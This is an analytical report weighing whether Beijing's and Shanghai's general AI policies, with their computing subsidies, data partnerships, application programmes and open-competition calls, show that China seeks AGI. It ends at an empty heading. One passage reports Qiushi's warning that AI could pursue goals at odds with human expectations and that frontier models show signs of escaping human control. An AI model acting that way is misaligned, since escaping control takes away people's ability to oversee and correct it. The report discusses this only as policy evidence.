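# Beijing's and Shanghai's general AI policies as evidence of whether China seeks AGI

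## What is in dispute, and how is Chinese AI policy made?

Since 2023 the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai have issued policies to promote 通用人工智能, which can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. Some analysts take these documents as proof of a national drive to build AGI, while others see ordinary industrial policy for large AI models and their uses. Soon after Beijing's first documents appeared, Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* described the city as taking the lead in implementing a national shift towards the technical path of the Western companies OpenAI and DeepMind. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer saw the programmes of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong as a turn towards AGI. The Skeptic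 replied that the details of those programmes dealt with health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. ChinaTalk found the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

### AGI, general-purpose AI and large models

AGI has no agreed definition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) gives a common one, AI that can match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. ChinaTalk's definition is stricter and requires systems to surpass people in essentially every relevant cognitive domain. General-purpose AI is a much weaker notion. It means any system that can do many different tasks, such as translating a letter, writing code and summarising a contract, whether or not it matches human performance. Its opposite is specialised AI, which does one job, such as face recognition.

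"Large model" is the usual term in Chinese policy for a big neural network trained on broad data. A neural network is a program that learns patterns by adjusting a vast number of numerical settings. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example, and they are already general-purpose AI. A city that subsidises large models therefore supports general-purpose AI whatever its officials think, but it is pursuing AGI only if they expect or want the models to lead there. Analysts also dispute whether officials mean general-purpose AI or AGI when they write 通用人工智能; the English "general AI" could mean either.

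### Four claims about intent

The statement that China seeks AGI can mean at least four things:

1. The state funds work labelled general AI.
2. Human-level AI is a national goal.
3. China's leaders think it is near.
4. They concentrate resources to reach it first.

Each claim can be true while the next is false, and much of the dispute comes from people using evidence for the modest claim about funding to support the claim about a race.

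After the Party leadership endorsed general AI in April 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made it a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) by 2025. American companies were by then building clusters of about 100,000. The funding round is good evidence that a ministry funded something called general AI, but the projects were too small to be much evidence of a race.

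The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is the best single text for judging whether general AI is a national goal. One clause in the official text, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会公报's *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), commits the country to "explore development paths" for general AI. In a post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum user took the clause as a commitment to develop AGI, while complaining that it filled less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Even if the clause does mean human-level AI, it does not show that the government believes such AI is close or is staking the budget on getting there first. The plan also lists controlled nuclear fusion among its frontier technologies, and a government can want fusion for decades without doing either. The same holds for the plan's "brain-inspired general intelligent systems", which appear in its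 entry on brain science, alongside the treatment of brain diseases. The separate entry on AI covers chips, software, model architectures, algorithms, data governance and safety.

Evidence that leaders think human-level AI is near has grown recently. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of machine self-improvement, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. A short version on the journal's website, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), also says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may still take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The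 warning gives no date for such an explosion and is part of an argument for shared international governance. Leaders who fully believed it might tighten control over AI companies rather than invest heavily in them.

The claim about a race depends on concentrated spending, and the sums announced can mislead. In January 2025 the Bank of China, a state bank, announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, at an event that every major ministry attended. But the package consists of equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing for the whole AI industry, including robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft. ChinaTalk's Believer fairly replies that the bank's chairman singled out computing centres in eight designated hubs as a priority. Even so, ChinaTalk found no centralised push in early 2025, and said it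 would change its view if the government or large investors radically centralised resources while changing their public tone.

Public statements in 2026 have mostly been about other things. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials intent on state control and on widespread use at home. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. The state news agency 新华社 singles out that line in its commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). Speeches to foreign guests are weak evidence, since a government that was racing would have reason to say the same thing.

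### Who issues what, and what follows from it

Chinese policy comes from two hierarchies, the Communist Party and the government, and at each level the Party body outranks its government counterpart. The significance of a phrase such as "general AI" depends a good deal on which body used it.

The Politburo, which in 2023 had 24 members drawn from the Party, the state and the army, is at the top of the policymaking system. After a meeting it publishes a short summary, known as a readout. A readout has no legal force or budget, but it carries political weight because lower-level officials have to show that they are acting on it. Funding follows only when ministries and localities turn its phrases into programmes. The April 2023 readout contained one sentence on general AI, in which the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to its development, build an innovation ecosystem and guard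 against risks. Heide identifies this as the first Politburo readout to promote general AI.

A five-year plan takes longer and passes through two bodies. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, a translation from Georgetown University, explains that the Party's Central Committee first adopts a proposal, which it did for the current plan on 23 October 2025, and that the legislature, the National People's Congress, then adopts a more detailed outline. Hubei Daily's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (2026), a newspaper printing of the outline, states in its first sentence that the outline is meant to set out "national strategic intent", fix the government's priorities and guide everyone else. Few documents are such direct evidence of what the centre, meaning the national Party and government leadership, wants.

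It is less clear how tightly a plan binds. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, says such plans shape officials' incentives, budgets and regulatory agendas for years. But in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, Paul Triolo calls five-year plans high-level guidance that long ago lost their "planning aura", and Ben Murphy finds that the new one has many aspirations but few specifics. Word counts don't settle how much AI matters in the plan either, since Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI and AI Safety in China counts 30. The clause on general AI specifies no funding amount, though the plan provides that central and local governments share the cost of major research tasks in general.

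Each March the premier also delivers a Government Work Report, which reviews the past year and sets the ministries' priorities for the next. The annual budget accompanies it. General AI appears in the 2026 five-year plan but not in the one-year work report from the same month. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, takes this as a sign that officials regard general AI as a longer-term goal. Her inference is reasonable, although work reports are short and omit much of what the state funds.

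The State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans and "opinions", which are instructions to ministries and provincial governments. They are not laws, but their recipients must carry them out, usually by writing their own plans. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the best-known example in English, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Its numerical targets are for the size of industry, with a core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan and related industries above 10 trillion by 2030. Documents of this rank do bring funding, though sometimes less than their tone suggests. ChinaTalk's Skeptic puts the AI "megaproject" of those years at $300 million, which officials spread over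 dozens of small research projects.

The State Council's August 2025 instructions on the AI+ initiative, a policy to spread AI through the economy, government and society, have the same standing. AI Safety in China points out that the five-year plan repeats many of their phrases almost word for word. A phrase can therefore appear first in a cabinet document and later in the higher-ranking plan, so the formal ranking does not show where an idea came from.

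Ministries work through notices, which govern their own programmes and the local offices under them and can bring money to projects they select. A common form is the open-competition call (揭榜挂帅), in which an authority publishes technical tasks and selects teams that apply to solve them. The new five-year plan endorses this procedure by name. Because a call lists concrete tasks, often with sizes and deadlines, it can reveal more about what officials expect than a grander document.

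Municipal measures (若干措施) are a city government's list of support policies for an industry, neither a law nor a national plan. They direct the city's own departments and districts and offer benefits to local companies and institutes. The city usually pays, or arranges for its state-owned firms to pay. Beijing's 2023 documents, for example, include subsidised computing power for teams based in the city. A city's longer-range plans also apply only within the city. Chongqing's AI plan to 2030, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), is addressed to the city's own districts, counties and departments and cites national plans as its basis. Its targets include a core industry above 250 billion yuan and a rate of use above 90% for AI devices and agents, neither of which measures progress towards human-level AI.

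Local governments have their own reasons to spend, too. Kendra Schaefer, also writing for DigiChina, describes local governments that raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand, and reads the new plan as the central government's attempt to regain control over where they are built.

### Why Beijing and Shanghai are special cases

Beijing and Shanghai are cities with the rank of provinces, so they answer directly to the central government. Each has a mayor, who runs the city government, and a Party secretary, who outranks the mayor and by custom sits on the Politburo.

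The custom still held in November 2026, when the Party secretaries of both cities were Politburo members: Chen Jining in Shanghai (陆 and 吴, *学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神中央宣讲团在上海宣讲*, Xinhua, 5 November 2026) and Yin Li in Beijing (新京报, *学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神中央宣讲团在北京宣讲*, 11 November 2026). The mayors, Zhu Zhongming in Shanghai (上海市人民政府, *上海市学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神中央宣讲团报告会举行 陈吉宁作宣讲报告*, 2026) and Yin Yong in Beijing (千龙网, *北京市委理论学习中心组召开学习（扩大）会议*, 2026), serve under them as deputy Party secretaries. These names may soon change, because the Beijing meeting that 千龙网 reported, held on 25 November, dealt with discipline during a coming turnover of leading posts.

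The central government has also given both cities a research role. The five-year plan lists three "international science and technology innovation centres": Beijing and Shanghai, each with its surrounding region, and the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area in the south. Beijing hosts many of the country's leading AI companies and institutes, and Heide notes that its city government works with national institutions to support them.

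A programme in Beijing or Shanghai is better evidence of national thinking than the same programme in an ordinary city would be, because the city's top official sits on the Politburo, which sets the national line. But he is only one of its members, and the city government adopts municipal measures without a Politburo vote. In English, "Beijing" can also mean China's national leadership, so a report that Beijing is backing general AI may refer to either the city or the national leadership.

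### Main documents, 2017 to 2026

- **July 2017:** The State Council releases the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- **April 2023:** A Politburo readout promotes general AI.
- **May 2023:** Beijing's city government issues its measures on general AI and an industry partnership plan.
- **Second half of 2023:** The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology includes general AI in a call for projects in future industries.
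- **Autumn 2023:** Shanghai issues its measures on large models.
- **March 2024:** The Government Work Report mentions the AI+ initiative.
- **March 2025:** The Government Work Report adds large models and embodied AI (AI that acts through a body, such as a robot).
- **April 2025:** The Politburo holds a study session on AI.
- **August 2025:** The State Council issues its opinions on the AI+ initiative.
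- **October 2025:** The Central Committee adopts its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan.
- **March 2026:** The National People's Congress adopts the outline of the plan, and the premier delivers the year's Government Work Report.
- **July 2026:** Xi Jinping sets out four points on AI development and governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

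## What did Beijing's 2023 measures order?

In February 2023 Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology published a white paper pledging to help large technology companies build a local rival to ChatGPT, according to Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023). The city did not yet have a policy on general AI. On 30 May it announced its measures on general AI, together with an implementation plan for the whole AI industry from 2023 to 2025.

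The measures (北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施) contain 21 points in five parts: computing power (points 1 to 3), data (4 to 6), large models and technical systems (7 to 11), applications (12 to 17) and supervision (18 to 21). In the English version on its website, the Beijing Municipal Government translates the disputed term as "artificial general intelligence" and writes "AGI" throughout, even when discussing customer support in finance. The English version also lacks several details that Heide found in the Chinese documents, so a detail's absence from it is weak evidence that the original lacks it too.

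### Status, drafts and the companion plan

AGORA's *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023), an entry in a policy database, wrongly lists the measures as proposed but not yet enacted. It dates the proposal to 30 May 2023, but China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reports that the city announced the finished policy that day, at the closing ceremony of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference. The database's text also matches the version on the city's website, and in July 2024 city departments named the measures among the documents they were carrying out. "Enacted" is also a poor word for municipal measures, which are not laws.

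The confusion may go back to a public draft from earlier in May. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Beijing to provide computing resources to AI firms* reported that the draft's stated aim was "grabbing and seizing" opportunities in large language models and AGI, and that it offered companies state-funded computing power. In the introduction to the final version, officials instead wrote about "rational, and sustainable growth" and preventing risks. The final version still covered computing power, data, models and regulation, so the visible change is mostly in tone. The new wording is closer to the Politburo's sentence from the month before, which also paired innovation with guarding against risk.

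More of the drafting history survives for the implementation plan. In the public draft, Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, officials listed the city's weaknesses: too little original innovation, core technologies under other people's control, a shortage of top researchers and scattered commercial use. The accompanying explanation, Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, set a 2025 target of a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan and growing more than 10% a year. One of its objectives was 国产替代, replacing foreign technology with domestic products. The corresponding line in the final English text, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), has the milder "independent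 accomplishments", though a translator may have made that change. The 16 tasks are in the same order in the draft and the final text.

Only the first of those tasks comes close to AGI. It supports basic theory and frontier research, including work on "general intelligent agents" and scientific computing. Most of the others deal with domestic chips, software frameworks, public data, start-ups, talent and places to try out new products. The plan also set up a city task force on AI and required annual action plans. The measures on general AI exist to implement this plan, according to their opening sentence. Beijing's general AI policy is therefore formally an instrument of its industrial policy, though the people who wrote it may have had a larger ambition.

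### Computing power and data

Officials began with computing power because the city's large-model teams could not get enough of it. Heide notes that one document calls the need "urgent" (紧迫) and links the shortage to American export controls on advanced chips.

The quickest remedy was the computing partnership (算力伙伴) in point 1, which relies on existing machines. Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center were to pool their capacity, the city would subsidise its use, and large-model teams based in Beijing would apparently get priority. A separate document, the General AI Industry Innovation Partnership Plan, extended the partnership beyond computing. The city enlisted 39 partners, including Alibaba and Baidu, to contribute computing power, large models, data, applications and investment, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech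 firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*.

Under point 2, the city would also build new capacity at the Beijing AI Public Computing Power Center and the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center. Point 3 is about making these machines usable together. Cloud providers run different chips and software, so a training job prepared for one may not run on another's machines. The city therefore planned a single platform to manage computing across several clouds, with faster optical links between the local clusters. It also meant to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei.

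Points 4 to 6 take a similar approach to data. The city committed to assembling large collections of Chinese text for pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model, and to letting companies trade data through licensed exchanges. Nine initial "data partners" (数据伙伴), including the Beijing Big Data Centre, were to supply material. Heide adds that the city was considering opening more of its own records to model developers.

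Much of this material is of little use until people annotate it, for example by outlining the objects in a photograph or grading a model's answers. Point 6 provides for a crowdsourcing platform where professionals would do this work in return for incentives. The English version is less clear about the "data training bases" in point 5. Under the city's later AI+ plan, a base would offer developers computing power, data, development tools and open-source communities in one place.

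All of this would help a company with a customer-service chatbot just as much as one that was trying to build AGI.

### Large models, evaluation and alignment

Points 7 to 10 cover the ordinary steps of large-model development. The city would support research on reasoning and better training algorithms, including efficient ways to split one training run across many processors. It would pay for tools to clean, label and screen training data. Point 10 concerns the software between a model and the chips it runs on, such as compilers, which translate a program into instructions for a particular chip. A Chinese chip without good software of this kind is hard to use even if its rated speed is high, so point 10 also supports the campaign to replace foreign hardware.

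Point 9 covers public evaluation. The city would have benchmarks developed for models that handle text, images and other kinds of data, and would open platforms where developers could have their models tested automatically. Heide reports that officials wanted independent non-profits to create the benchmarks. Developers that test their own models have an interest in good results, and a shared test also lets buyers such as hospitals and banks compare products.

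He noticed a more surprising interest in "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐) in the Chinese documents, which the city's English version does not mention. This means making a model do what people actually mean, and it is a central part of safety research at some Western companies that aim at AGI. But it is also what turns a raw language model, which merely continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions, so every company that sells a chatbot needs it. The phrase shows that the drafters knew the technical literature, but it is at best weak evidence that they were preparing for human-level AI.

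### Point 11 and the six fields of application

In Point 11, by contrast, the city commits to developing basic theory for general AI and exploring new paths through general agents, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI. A general agent is a system that can find and carry out many kinds of task in a changing environment. Embodied AI has a body, real or simulated, and brain-inspired AI borrows from the structure or workings of the brain.

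Point 11 is the best evidence in the measures that somebody in the city government had more than chatbots in mind. If general AI had meant only the large models in the preceding points, officials would have had little reason to look for other routes to it. But at least part of the point endorsed work already under way. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) dates from September 2020, according to its 2026 brochure.

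The six points that follow it are about uses:

- **Government services (12):** answering questions about policy, responding to residents' requests and simplifying applications.
- **Medicine (13):** guiding patients to the right service, assisting diagnosis and treatment, and managing disease.
- **Science (14):** cooperation between laboratories, with new materials and drugs as the examples.
- **Finance (15):** risk control, investment advice and customer support.
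- **Driving (16):** combining data from different sensors, and sharing datasets for self-driving cars.
- **City management (17):** large models for the "urban brain", a system that gathers city data to support officials' decisions.

In the Beijing Municipal Government's English version, these six points take up roughly 300 words and point 11 about 45. The translators shortened the text, so the ratio is only a rough guide. How the city planned to carry out the points is more informative. It planned open-competition calls for finance and offered shared datasets for driving. The English version includes no facility, partner or selection procedure for point 11, and no budget for any of the 21 points. The six points also refer to "AGI technologies" that departments and companies can apply now, which can only mean existing AI.

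Point 14 complicates the comparison a little, because AI for science is both an application and a kind of research, and a model that helped discover drugs might also advance AI. But the point's examples are materials and medicines, and nothing in it requires a system with broad human abilities.

### Supervision

In the last part, officials tried to make regulation less burdensome. Point 18 provides for trials of lighter supervision in parts of Zhongguancun, the city's technology district. Point 19 provides for regular contact with companies, including help with security assessments and algorithm filing (registering an algorithm with regulators). According to Heide, models with "social mobilisation capabilities" (社会动员能力), meaning the power to influence public opinion on a large scale, must pass a security assessment. Point 20 covers network security and personal data.

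Point 21 covers the management of "principles and codes of conduct in scientific activities". Under it, the city would create a public service platform for ethics and train people in ethical review. The Chinese explanation of the implementation plan uses a plainer name for the corresponding task, 伦理治理, or ethics governance. In the implementation plan, officials added expert re-examination of reviews of high-risk research and a commitment to make AI systems robust, explainable, fair and safe.

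Officials name risks to public opinion, data and research ethics. The English version sets no limit on a model's abilities and has no procedure for a system that approaches human performance. A government that thought such a system was close would probably have at least mentioned the subject, although few governments had written rules of that kind in 2023.

### The policies that followed

The first major successor was the AI+ action plan for 2024 and 2025, which came in July 2024. City departments wrote it to carry out the "spirit" of both the measures and the implementation plan, according to CSET's translation, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), which renders the term in the title of the 2023 measures as "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". By the end of 2025 the city was to have three to five advanced foundation models (large models that others can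 adapt), 100 good models for particular industries and 1,000 success stories. The plan is a formal administrative document, since it appears in the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Justice's register of such documents, *2024年10月北京市人民政府备案登记的行政规范性文件目录* (2024).

The plan's projects are nearly all applications. Five large "benchmark" projects cover robotics, education, health care, culture and transport, and ten pilots range from scientific research and the courts to the power grid and the screening of online content. The city selects one team for each benchmark project and up to three for each pilot by open competition, then pays a share of the cost, up to 50 million yuan. Joint research platforms, which are also for applications, can get up to 50 million yuan too. Smaller users receive "model vouchers" to spend on accessing or adapting a large model, and the city redeems up to 100 million yuan of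 these a year. The plan also introduces "ethical alignment evaluations" of models in real use, which differ from research on intent alignment. CSET's translation of the plan contains the term for general AI only in the title of the 2023 measures and in the name of the partnership plan, which the city promised to deepen.

Later policies did not support the three new paths in point 11 equally. Embodied AI did well, as the 2024 plan made robotics its first benchmark project, with a testing ground for robots in warehouses, factories, homes and hospitals. Brain-inspired AI has no project in that plan, but it reappeared in February 2025 in draft measures of Zhongguancun Science City, a technology zone within Beijing. Officials there proposed up to 300 million yuan a year for research on disruptive technology, with up to 30 million for a single project, and listed new model architectures and brain-inspired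 AI as examples of "new paths". In the same draft, they proposed up to 300 million yuan a year for computing subsidies, with more generous terms for companies that use Chinese chips.

In January 2026 the city issued a new action plan to build a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan within two years (Xinhua, *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan*, 2026). Wang (2026), a reporter for China City News, lists its nine "actions": technical innovation, computing, data, applications, AI for science, embodied AI, the innovation ecosystem, open source and safety governance. General AI is not among them. Officials also promised much stronger original work in basic theory, a computing cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI processors, more than 100 benchmark applications and at least 10 newly listed AI companies. A team pursuing AGI could use a cluster of that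 size, but the city presents it as a way to secure its own supply of computing power.

AI for science, which point 14 covered in a few sentences, has since become a separate line of policy with two plans. Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) describes the first, for 2025 to 2027, as China's first local policy dedicated to AI for science. Within a year the city had announced the second, for 2026 to 2028. Its 18 tasks include laboratories that can run experiments autonomously, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026).

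The nearest successor in form is a set of measures on AI agents that Beijing issued on 23 July 2026. Agents are programs, usually built on a large model, that carry out tasks for a user. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) summarises the policy as stronger foundation models, agents in everyday devices, support for one-person companies, and business models that sell tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes), agents or results as a service. Every district must choose one priority area for applications. The agents in the 2026 measures are mainly products, unlike the "general agents" of point 11, which were a research path.

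In the city's digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030, officials set a target of raising tokens generated per kilowatt-hour from 5 million to 20 million. They also want monthly users of online government services to grow from about 24 million to 30 million, and online medical consultations from 2.6 million to 6 million a year. The government service and medical targets continue the work of points 12 and 13, while the token target measures efficiency.

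### What the city carried out

Beijing has delivered most clearly on computing power. The state-owned Beijing Energy Holding runs the city's public AI computing platform, which opened with a planned first phase of 500 petaflops, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing launches state-backed AI platform to meet country’s rising demand*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) announced that the platform had passed 10,000 petaflops by March 2025. China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions* describes a computing plan that officials had adopted by then, covering 2024 to 2027, to shift from scattered facilities to large clusters.

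Beijing's total computing capacity reached 60,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, up 38,000 that year, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). The target for 2027 is about 200,000. To reach it, officials plan large clusters in Hebei and Tianjin and more supply from Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai, China Daily (2026) reported. The regional cooperation of 2023 has thus spread well beyond the neighbouring provinces.

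The other instruments have developed too. In the first half of 2026, the city and its districts jointly issued vouchers for computing power and data, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026). A newer alliance resembles the partnership plan. Li's *Beijing sets out plan to lead China's AI drive* (2025) describes the "Beijing Solution", in which more than 30 companies back a consortium of hardware suppliers, model developers and application companies.

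Wang reports an official estimate that Beijing's core AI industry was on course to reach 450 billion yuan in 2025, 50% above the target in the 2023 drafting note. This growth is weak evidence of the measures' effect, since companies such as ByteDance, which owns the popular Doubao chatbot, would have grown without them. The new target of a trillion yuan looks harder to reach. The city aims for just over 550 billion yuan in 2026, so the industry would have to nearly double in 2027 to meet the target on time.

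Point 11 has produced results on a smaller scale. In 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that it calls a general agent, and the Zhongguancun Forum chose it as one of the year's ten major achievements, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024). In 2026 the city's market regulator published a local standard for testing general AI in the home, which has been in force since 1 September. The city's science commission proposed the standard, and BIGAI drafted it with Peking University, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. It prints the English "artificial general intelligence" beside the Chinese term for general AI, which it defines as AI that learns and generalises efficiently and can generate and complete tasks that nobody defined in advance.

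In the first half of the test, testers give a system several types of household task, some of them irrelevant, and record how often it correctly completes the relevant ones and ignores the rest. The score is T = μ − λσ, where μ is the average accuracy across task types, σ is the standard deviation of those accuracies, and λ sets the penalty for uneven performance. In the second half, testers give no instructions, and the system has to decide what needs doing. It scores well if its choices match a household's real needs and cover many types of task.

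An appendix to the standard gives results for two unnamed models on eight tasks in a simulated home. With λ set to 1, they score 0.172 and 0.108. Applying the same formula to the table's results for human children gives about 0.55. The better model scored slightly higher than the children at packing a suitcase (55% to 52%) but much lower at building with blocks (13% to 74%).

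## What did Shanghai's measures order?

Shanghai followed Beijing about five months later with *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023－2025年）* (roughly, "measures to promote the innovative development of large AI models"). The term for general AI appears only twice, in the covering notice and in the first of the 11 points.

In the covering notice, city departments wrote that they wanted to foster an innovation ecosystem for general AI, which is close to the Politburo's sentence of April 2023. The introduction to the measures has a very similar passage, but it calls the ecosystem "open and safe" and doesn't mention general AI. Point 1 promises support for research on the basic theory of general AI, AI for science, embodied AI and large models for cities, and for new model architectures and training methods. It is the closest match to point 11 of Beijing's measures and gives just as little detail, with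 no institute, sum or deadline named.

Shanghai's Economy and Informatization Commission, the city's industry department, also quoted the Politburo's sentence near the top of *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023), a list of exemplary uses of AI. The first entry is the use of large models in manufacturing, finance, medicine, education and other industries. Such a list was bound to be about uses, but the commission's officials evidently saw nothing odd in citing general AI as a reason for it.

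### The 2022 regulation behind the measures

The measures rest on a local law, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例*, the city's regulation on promoting the AI industry. The standing committee of Shanghai's legislature passed it on 22 September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The aims in its first article are to strengthen the AI industry, increase original innovation, and integrate AI with the economy, daily life and city governance. According to *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*, an overview by the Chinese news site Jiemian, the regulation also has rules on data use and the trading of algorithms, which made the law more predictable for companies and investors.

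Officials cited this regulation again in the city's AI plan of December 2024 and in the general AI call of April 2025. Shanghai's work on general AI is therefore formally part of industrial policy, as Beijing's is. This is weak evidence about what officials privately hoped for, because a department that wanted to fund AGI research would probably have cited the same regulation.

Shanghai's commissions for industry, planning and science issued the 2023 measures with the city's finance bureau and the Party's cyberspace office. The measures are dated 20 October 2023 and took effect that day. *Measures in Shanghai to Promote the Innovative Development of Large-Scale AI Models* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the date as 7 November, and Jiemian also gives November, which may be when the city made them public.

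### Rewards, computing power and data

Under point 1, developers of large models can win "special rewards" for major results, but the city did not say how big the rewards would be or what counts as a major result. It also promised large models priority in existing city funds for emerging industries, industrial upgrading and major science projects.

Only the computing support in point 3 has a stated rate. Shanghai planned a platform to schedule computing power across the city. Local developers who rented capacity through it for work on large models could recover up to 10% of the rent, depending on the size of the cluster and their results. Operators could earn a reward of unstated size if they installed computing capacity in Shanghai by the end of 2024 and let the platform schedule it. The city offered suitable data centres faster handling of energy quotas and planned links of at least 100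 gigabits a second between them.

Under point 4, Shanghai's own chip companies would get help in making chips and software work together, and chances to test their chips at scale on large models. For data, the city would form an alliance to assemble and share corpora, the collections of text and other material that developers train models on. Members would earn rewards based on their contributions, and the Shanghai Data Exchange would open a section for trading corpora.

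Evaluation also had a commercial purpose, because a good test result could help a developer find customers. The city wanted to host a national centre that tests large models for performance, safety, ethics and compatibility. In point 6, it encouraged state-owned companies and public institutions to open their operations to large models and to prefer products that had been tested. The fields for demonstration projects include manufacturing, drugs, chips, teaching, finance, design, self-driving cars, robots and digital government. Point 7 adds AI for science, such as weather forecasting.

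The remaining points cover districts for AI companies, recruitment, open-source projects, investment funds and help with the security assessments that regulators require. Nothing in the measures deals with systems that approach human abilities. A company could use almost all of this support to build and sell an ordinary large model.

### The open-competition call of April 2025

Shanghai's industry commission put general AI in the title of a programme on 17 April 2025, when it invited teams to take on "new-generation general AI innovation tasks". In the call (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, 2025), the commission wrote that general AI had entered a new stage, with features such as autonomous learning, human-machine cooperation, and the combination of text, images and other data. It named five fields as new priorities for general AI.

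| Direction | Main tasks | Intended uses |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied intelligence | Robot planning and movement control, dexterous hands, joints, batteries and chips; training data, computing facilities and shared test platforms | Robots that work autonomously in real settings |
| Scientific intelligence | Models that combine data with known scientific mechanisms; research agents; new simulation software | Drugs, protein structures, diagnosis, materials, energy systems and extreme weather |
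| Spatial intelligence | Perceiving and generating three-dimensional space; processing long sequences; linking the physical world to a digital one | Virtual worlds, augmented reality and robot navigation |
| Swarm intelligence | Coordinating many different agents in open environments; joint decisions; learning across separate data holders | Drone swarms, factory devices and city management |
| Brain-inspired intelligence | Models of neurons, dendrites and working memory; detailed simulation of biological brains | Intelligent computing, simulation of complex systems and brain-computer interfaces |

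The commission offered the same support in all five directions: introductions to customers and partners, help in working with universities, and access to district policies. Only "especially good" projects could receive money from the city's industrial development fund, with additional district funding, and the call contains no amounts. A later policy, from July 2025, offered up to 50 million yuan in matching support to teams in national projects and open-competition tasks, which may have included those in the call.

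The commission set no numerical targets and instead required applicants to propose their own goals for 2027, along with technical indicators and a way of testing them. Applicants would have two years to finish, after which officials would assess the results and choose the winners. The commission does not appear to have published a list of selected teams or a new edition of the call in 2026, so it is hard to say how much work resulted from the call.

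This call is stronger evidence of interest in AGI than the 2023 measures. Large language models are only one part of it, and some tasks address well-known weaknesses of current AI. For example, the brain-inspired direction is meant to reduce energy use and "catastrophic forgetting", a neural network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones. A researcher who doubted that larger language models would lead to human-level AI might well choose several of these fields.

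The application form seems more commercial. Applicants had to explain the "significant value" of their technology to industry and compare its efficiency, accuracy or energy use with those of existing products. Each proposal had to fit a single direction. Applicants could also describe how their work combined several of the technologies, but the words "if any" made this optional. Officials who wanted one broadly capable system would have had good reason to require this description, although they may have expected the fields to converge later.

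In Shanghai, "general AI" also had loose boundaries and did not refer to a fixed research programme. The industry ministry's call, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (工业和信息化部, 2023), listed general AI separately from humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Shanghai adopted the same procedure but included both technologies in general AI. Three months later, the same city commission listed "new-generation general AI" separately from embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces.

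### Basic research on "general AI large models"

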